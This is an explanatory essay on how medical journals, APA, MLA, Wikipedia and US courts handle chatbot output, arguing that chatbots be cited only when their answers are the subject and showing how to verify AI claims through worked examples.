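Medical journals are among the strictest about AI-generated text. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI in January. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* states: "Referencing AI-generated material as the primary source is not acceptable." A chatbot also may not be listed as an author. Researchers may use one to prepare an article if they explain in both the cover letter and the article how they used it, and a journal may treat failure to disclose this as misconduct.

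The committee's reason is that a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that AI tools may use information without crediting its source, so authors have to find and cite the right sources themselves. The committee does not define "primary source" there. A study of how chatbots answer medical questions has to quote their answers, and it seems sensible to treat those answers as data rather than references for medical facts.

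The American Psychological Association (APA), whose citation style is common well beyond psychology, is more permissive. In 2023, it told writers to cite ChatGPT as software, because other readers could not retrieve a chat and, unlike a letter, a chat had no person to cite. It revised this advice in September 2025, by which time many chatbots offered links to individual conversations. The table draws on two summaries of the current advice, UBC Library's *Generative AI and ChatGPT* and Swinburne's *Generative AI Tools* (2026).

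| What the AI tool did | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Supplied ideas or information for the text | Cite the conversation, with its date and link |
| Found a source | Check the source and cite that |
| Translated a source for the writer's own understanding | Cite the original source |
| Edited or translated the writer's own prose | Disclose this and cite the tool in general |
| Made suggestions as a built-in feature of a word processor | Nothing |

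In the first row, evidence and disclosure are hard to tell apart. The citation records that information came from a chatbot, but a reader could easily take it as support for the information. Because the entry begins with the company's name, as in "OpenAI (2025)", it also looks as if OpenAI had made the claim. APA does not intend the citation to replace checking. Oklahoma State University's *AI in Academic Research and Writing*, which paraphrases APA's advice, tells writers to verify generated text against reliable sources.

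The Modern Language Association (MLA), whose style is common in the humanities, does not treat an AI tool as an author, and its entries begin with a description of the prompt. In March 2023, MLA told writers to cite a tool whenever they quote or paraphrase its output, and to acknowledge other uses, such as editing, in a note or the text. In its August 2025 revision, reproduced in St. Charles Community College's *Citation Guides*, MLA asks for the model's name and, where possible, a stable link to the conversation.

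One of MLA's examples is a sentence about how places in Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park* reflect the morality of the people who live in them. It ends with part of a ChatGPT prompt, "Describe the theme", in brackets, where a reader would expect a critic's name or a page number from the novel. The citation correctly identifies the source of the idea, but readers can check whether the idea is right only by going to the novel.

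MLA also tells writers to check any sources that a chatbot names, and its own 2023 post shows why. The post pictured ChatGPT's "list of scholarly sources" on *The Great Gatsby*. A reader commented that the first item, an essay by the Fitzgerald scholar Bruccoli, was not in the contents of the book that supposedly contained it.

If an answer includes links, MLA wants writers to open them and cite what they find. According to the *MLA 9th Edition Style Guide* from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez, MLA regards Google's AI Overviews as search results, which can't be cited as a work. A page from the school AISL repeats an example from MLA's editors in which an Overview listed "I 'liked' her post on Facebook" as an example of scare quotes, but the linked page had used that sentence to show when not to use scare quotes.

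*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors voted in March to bar text generated by language models from new and existing articles. The earlier guideline covered only articles that a model wrote from scratch. Editors may still use a model to refine their own prose if they review the changes and the model adds no content. Wikipedia's page on large language models lists invented statements, unverifiable claims and bias as reasons for the restrictions. Its page on artificial intelligence reports that editors gave a similar warning in their own discussions, to check the facts in generated text and never use it straight from ChatGPT.

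Courts have to decide whether a judge or jury may rely on machine output. In August 2025, the US federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It covered machine output that a party presents without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such output only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which includes sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, reliably applied. Without such a rule, a party might avoid questions about reliability by not calling an expert. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

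A party who wanted to use a chatbot's answer from memory as expert evidence could find that standard hard to meet, since the developer may not disclose the training data. If a transcript is offered only to show what a chatbot told a customer, for example in a lawsuit over bad advice, it must be genuine, but the advice in it can be completely wrong.

### Should anyone cite a chatbot?

In 2024, Nogueira and Rein argued in *The Scholarly Kitchen*, a blog about academic publishing, that writers should disclose their use of chatbots but never cite them as sources. Their main reason is that someone must be responsible for what a source says. If a writer quotes Darwin's remark that "the crust of the earth is a vast museum" and gives the edition and page, readers know who made the claim and where to find it. Replacing Darwin's name with "OpenAI" would imply that the company stands behind the sentence.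 A United Nations report may not name an individual author, but the people who issued it can answer for it. The argument is as strong now as in 2024, because sharing a conversation does not make anyone at OpenAI responsible for what it contains.

The objection that nobody can retrieve a chatbot's answer has become weaker. When Swinburne tested shared links, readers could add to the conversation, but only they seemed to see their additions, so everyone else still saw the original. A link can stop working, though, and asking the same question again may produce a different answer. As McMaster University Library notes, APA's own journals require authors to upload the full output. This gives readers a more durable record.

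Links in a chatbot's answer can help a writer trace its evidence, although audits have found that many cited pages do not support the text. If a linked page does support the claim, the writer can cite that page as evidence instead of the chatbot.

One reader of the blog objected that scholars have long cited personal communications, which nobody can check once the source has died. Someone replied that these at least come from a human. The difference matters because readers can consider what a historian who wrote a letter was in a position to know.

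Nogueira and Rein also argue that citing chatbots pollutes the record by presenting predicted text as established fact, which later models may then learn. Suppose an article cites a chatbot for the false claim that Penn's academy opened in 1749. A second article might cite the first, repeating the error without mentioning the chatbot. But leaving the chatbot citation out of the first article would be worse, because even that article's readers would not know where the date came from. The pollution comes from repeating an unchecked claim, whether or not it is cited.

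They also argue that nobody could enforce a duty to cite chatbots, since editors cannot reliably detect generated text. Nobody could enforce the disclosure they recommend either, for the same reason. They hope social norms will work where enforcement cannot, as with the expectation that scholars read the papers they cite.

The case for citation starts from honesty, since writers should say when they use words or ideas from elsewhere. Nogueira and Rein accept this but prefer a declaration like those for conflicts of interest, perhaps with a special mark for sentences copied from a chatbot. Either method would tell readers what the writer used, but neither credits the people whose work the model learned from, so citation has less of an advantage over a declaration than it seems.

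Citing the conversation is therefore appropriate when writers are discussing what the chatbot generated, and they can disclose other uses in a citation or a note. To support the truth of a claim, they need a source they have read. Some guides still advise otherwise. For example, the University of Minnesota tells students to cite generative AI when using its information "to defend a point", which ICMJE's rule would not allow in a medical journal.

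### Checking a claim before repeating it

The University of Nevada, Reno advises students to check AI-generated claims more carefully when the stakes are higher. A quick search may be enough for a minor detail, but not for a claim with real consequences. If an answer names a book or article, students should search for it directly, because it may not exist.

Asking a second chatbot is easy but provides only weak confirmation. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so the answers they agreed on would be right about 94% of the time. If shared training data made them give identical answers to half of the questions, and their errors on the rest were independent, that figure would fall to about 86%. If they always gave identical answers, it would be 80%, the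 same as for one model alone.

Real models can be close to that last case when they are wrong, as the test on Colombian law showed. Disagreement between models is more useful, because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

### A settled fact: when did Penn receive its college charter?

A chatbot will probably answer 1755. The reader should compare that date with the charter itself, or a copy from the university's archives, and check that the document is the college's charter, not an earlier paper about the academy.

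Asking in French or trying another model would add little evidence. A French page about Penn probably took the date from an English one, and several models may have learned it from the same few websites. The charter can settle the question whether or not the answers agree, and the writer can then cite it.

The date of Penn's founding depends on what counts as a founding, so the charter cannot settle it. A careful writer would attribute the date, as in "Penn dates its founding to 1740", and cite the university.

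### A recent local rule: can a landlord evict a tenant without giving a reason?

A Canadian guide to legal citation, which UBC Library summarises, shows how to cite ChatGPT's answer to "when can landlords evict tenants?" The sample citation mentions further prompts about the jurisdiction and type of tenancy. Those details and the date can change the answer.

Suppose the tenant rents privately in Leeds. The Renters' Rights Act became law in October 2025, but the government decided that its ban on evicting private tenants in England without a reason would start on 1 May 2026. A news story from November 2025 could correctly report that Parliament had banned these evictions and still mislead a tenant who received a notice that winter. A model trained before the Act might give the old rule, and one that searches the web might find a page about Scotland or Wales, which have their own housing laws.

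The tenant should open the Act on the official legislation website and check where it applies, when each part took effect and whether anyone has amended it since. The tenant should then compare this with current government guidance and the date on the eviction notice. The UAGC Writing Center advises students to check the dates of an AI answer's sources and to consult an authoritative source if those sources are out of date.

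Two models could both give the old rule because their training data ended before the rule changed. If both searched the web, they could have found the same outdated page. For an essay, the Act is the source to cite. A tenant who could lose their home should also ask a housing adviser, since the Act alone may not show whether a particular notice is valid.

### A contested political judgement: is China a democracy?

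No single document can settle whether China is a democracy, but some of the relevant facts are easy to check. China's electoral law lets voters directly elect deputies to local congresses, which then choose the deputies to higher ones. In a 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, the government argues that its system is democratic. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research organisation that rates political systems, classifies China as an autocracy. A reader should read all three sources and compare what each means by democracy, including whether it requires that voters be able to remove the ruling party.

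Here it helps to ask the chatbot in both Chinese and English, and to reword the question to remove any hint of the expected answer. If the answers differ, the reader should investigate further, since the difference doesn't show which answer is right. If they match, the model may still have the same slant in both languages, as DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to.

A model from another country may produce arguments that the first one omitted. But agreement between two models is especially weak evidence on a question like this, because both may be repeating a judgement learned from the same state scripts, or from the same Western newspapers and political scientists.

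A writer could state that V-Dem classifies China as an autocracy while the Chinese government calls it a democracy, citing each for its own position. The chatbot belongs in the references only if the writer is discussing how it answered. The citation should then include the exact question, its language, the model and the date, because changing any of these could have changed the answer.
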